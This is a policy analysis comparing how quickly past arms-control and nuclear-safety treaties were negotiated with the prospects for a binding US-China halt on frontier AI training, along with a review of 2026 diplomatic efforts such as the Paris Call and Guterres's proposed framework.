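| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | November 1981 | 8 December 1987 | 1 June 1988 | 6½ years |
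| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | 13 January 1993 | 29 April 1997 | About 17 years |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | January 1994 | 24 September 1996 | Never | Not applicable |

In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Their negotiators settled the text in ten days, and the US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. But the three governments had been discussing a test ban since 1958, and the Americans and British had proposed a partial ban in August 1962, two months before the Cuban missile crisis frightened both sides.

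The negotiators also left out underground tests, which were the hardest part. Banning them would have required inspections, and the two sides could not agree on how many. Each side could detect atmospheric tests from outside the other's territory, so the treaty needed no inspectors.

The 1986 convention followed the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant on 26 April. Soviet officials told other countries nothing for two days, until workers at a Swedish plant detected the fallout. Five months after the accident, members of the IAEA adopted the convention, which obliges a government to warn others promptly if radiation from an accident may cross its borders. The IAEA had published guidelines on the subject the year before, which gave the drafters a starting point. The convention needed only three countries' consent to take effect and did not require any country to close a reactor.

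The Chemical Weapons Convention took much longer because it requires governments to destroy their stockpiles and opens private chemical plants to inspectors. It also needed 65 ratifications to take effect. The negotiators of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which would also ban underground tests, chose a worse rule, under which 44 named countries must all ratify the treaty before it takes effect. The US Senate rejected it in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, and nine of the 44 ratifications are still missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia. The drafters of an AI treaty would do better to let it take effect once the United States and China have ratified it.

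### How an AI halt compares

A halt would at first need only the United States and China, which have most of the computing power, and the few places that make the chips and chipmaking machines, such as Taiwan and the Netherlands.

Preparation is only partly done. Researchers have written several drafts, but the American and Chinese governments have not negotiated over any of them. By 1963 the diplomats had spent years learning which clauses the other side would refuse, while American and Chinese officials do not yet know whether the other side would even consider a halt.

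A halt would also be much broader than the agreements that moved quickly. The 1963 treaty has five short articles, while Scher and colleagues use fifteen long ones to cover chips, training runs, research and inspections. Negotiators could copy the 1963 approach by limiting only training runs on the largest clusters and leaving the rest for later. But satellites can show only that those data centres exist, not what they are running, whereas an atmospheric nuclear test leaves evidence that it took place. Even a narrow halt would therefore need either inspectors or an order to switch the largest clusters off.

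The missile treaty of 1987 is the best guide to how long a binding AI agreement would take, because it involved two rival powers and detailed inspections. Political disagreement, including a long break in the talks, took up most of its six and a half years. Once Mikhail Gorbachev agreed in February 1987 to deal with these missiles separately from other weapons, the two sides finished the text in just over nine months, and it took effect six months later. At that pace, an AI halt would take about 15 months from the political decision. Scher and colleagues would then allow another 120 days for governments to register their chips. That would be too slow if the most alarming forecasts for 2027 are right.

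The summer's security incidents frightened many people, but they killed nobody and did not force governments to respond the way Chernobyl did. A worse incident might produce a treaty faster, but relying on such an incident would be reckless because supporters want a halt to prevent an accident that nobody could undo.

The greatest difference is how much countries would have to give up. The United States and the Soviet Union kept testing underground after the 1963 treaty, and most of their tests came after it. Countries also kept their reactors running after 1986. A halt would stop the main work of some of the world's most valuable companies, which would give them a strong reason to slow down ratification.

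Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) are more hopeful. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, they point out that people have governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and think people must now do the same for AI. Ahmet Üzümcü used to head the organisation that enforces the chemical weapons treaty, so he knows that such agreements can work, although that treaty took 17 years.

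### What governments could do in the meantime

With **parallel national pauses**, each country could stop by its own decision as long as the other did. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried this with nuclear testing before they had a treaty. All three stopped in late 1958, and the pause lasted almost three years. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961 and set off the largest bomb ever exploded two months later, so it had evidently been preparing during the pause. France, which had promised nothing, had tested its first bomb in 1960.

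Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, warned on 16 September that "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied" voluntary pauses would not solve the problem. The two governments could avoid some of these faults by starting on the same day, setting the same limit on training runs and exchanging lists of their largest data centres, but either could still restart without notice. The American president would also need the companies' cooperation or a new law.

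Governments can agree to apply a treaty provisionally, before they have ratified it. The 1986 convention expressly allowed this. Provisional application can last for decades. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which set the rules for much of world trade, applied provisionally from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995. However, a US president could apply an AI treaty provisionally only as far as existing American law allowed, so it would bind the government more firmly than it would bind AI companies.

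A UN Security Council resolution can bind every UN member without ratification if the Council finds a threat to international peace. On 28 September 2001, 17 days after the September 11 attacks, the Council ordered all countries to make financing terrorism a crime. A resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, France or Britain. It could quickly extend an American and Chinese halt to all other countries, but the United States and China would have to agree first, and Russia could veto it.

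Governments also differ about whether the Council should have this role, and at least one has suggested something much weaker than a ban. When members discussed AI in 2025, Slovenia suggested regular briefings, and even France, which supports debating AI there, wanted the Council to work alongside other processes, according to the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank.

The United States and China could conclude a short agreement and invite others to join. The United States and Russia did something similar over Syria in 2013. Just over three weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus, they agreed on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons, and the Security Council made it binding 13 days later. The plan did not remove all the weapons, as Syria's later use of sarin showed. The two powers were also disarming another country, which is much easier than stopping their own programmes.

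A core agreement would leave most countries out of the drafting. The prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, complained in November that small states often have no say in rules that affect them, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Excluded governments might be slower to join, and some could host data centres for companies escaping the halt.

These methods would work best together. The two governments could begin with matching pauses on the largest training runs, then sign a short agreement and apply it provisionally while Congress considered it. They could ask the Security Council to extend it to other countries once both had shown they were complying.

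### Where the multilateral efforts stand

The legal scholars Harold Hongju Koh, a former State Department legal adviser, and Beatrice Walton argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (2026) that the company chiefs' warnings demand urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. They published the article on 16 September, four days after Amodei asked for a slowdown. Regulation could take many forms short of a halt, and diplomacy in the following weeks produced only the mildest of them.

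On 21 September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. Two days later Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the Security Council, along with Yoshua Bengio. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) describes what they wanted:

- Altman said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that people can align, monitor and keep them safe. He also asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and risks.
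- Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and ways for states to assess frontier AI and verify what others do.
- Bengio wanted a shared definition of an AI incident, a common system for reporting incidents, and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design.

Altman's principle could stop a training run if a government enforced it, but he presented it as a duty for companies. Amodei's narrow agreements follow the logic of 1963. They would be fairly easy to sign because they would not restrict the race itself, and the Biological Weapons Convention already bans governments from making biological weapons by any method. The executives could not commit any government to these ideas.

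### The Paris Call

On 9 November the French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first signatories as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The organisers left the call open to others. The next day Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but no longer listed the Japanese company Sakana AI. By 23 November, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

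The companies promised to build ways to shut down their models, even during training and internal use. This promise comes closest to what supporters of a halt want, because a halt would require companies to be able to stop training runs. But the companies did not say when they would shut a model down, and they agreed to support independent testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments promised safe channels for whistleblowers. All the signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to work on rapid alerts about serious incidents.

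The versions of the call differ even on verification, the listed area that would matter most for a treaty. The French government's version (Élysée, *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, 2026) and the Dutch version both name verification among the areas that urgently need results, but the Canadian version omits the word.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacked force. Macron wants governments to require companies to accept its principles before selling AI in their markets. That would give it some force, because even companies from countries that had not signed would have to comply or lose customers. Britain hopes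 to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (Libnanews, 2026).

### Guterres's framework

At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", with independent and credible oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent evaluation of advanced models. The next day he told the Security Council that countries also needed common ways to verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

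The framework would not be binding. "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation," Guterres's envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said before the summit, in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Countries could use it to build their own safety systems. The organisers planned no negotiated outcome and kept military AI off the agenda. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that the summit's closing appeal mainly sought investment to help poorer countries build and test AI.

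That help would also matter to a treaty. Gill said that rich countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents and low-income countries have six, so many governments could not check compliance on their own territory. By then the Finnish and Norwegian declaration had also gathered support from 32 countries and the European Commission, but none of these texts would require a company to stop anything.

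Guterres leaves office at the end of December. As of late November, governments had not chosen his successor, who may have other priorities. In September 2025 more than 200 public figures, including former leaders and Nobel laureates, asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, a deadline that is about to pass, according to Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025). According to The Stack, there are signs that UN leaders will push for a meeting in May 2027 to start considering a treaty, which would begin the first step, the mandate.

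### Whether haste would produce bad law

Diplomats who write a treaty in weeks will make mistakes, and a single country may then be able to block a correction. Domestic regulators can correct their own rules without another country's permission. *A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* (2026), a law journal article, asks a more basic question: whether governments should use international law to govern AI at all.

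The best way to reach a binding agreement quickly is to make the first one short and easy to revise. The 1972 US-Soviet missile freeze was set to last only five years because both sides meant to replace it with something better. When it expired in 1977 without a successor, each government said it would keep to the limits while talks continued.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, shows how to revise limits quickly. If its members cannot reach consensus, a large enough majority can tighten the limits on chemicals that the treaty already covers, and the change binds everyone without a new round of ratification. The original treaty required members to halve their use of the main chemicals, and within five years they had agreed to end it almost completely. Governments could use the same procedure to lower a compute cap as algorithms improve.

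In 2006 a US federal appeals court held that some later decisions by the protocol's members were not law that American courts could enforce. Congress would therefore have to write the procedure for changing the cap into the domestic law, and it might refuse to let a foreign vote change the rules for American companies.

Expiry dates also create a risk that a treaty will lapse with no replacement, as New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, did in February 2026. If an AI halt expired after two years, companies could spend those years preparing for the next race, and either country could end the halt by refusing to renew it. Negotiators could reduce this risk by letting only the limits on training expire. The chip register and the inspectors' right of access should continue because they take longest to set up.
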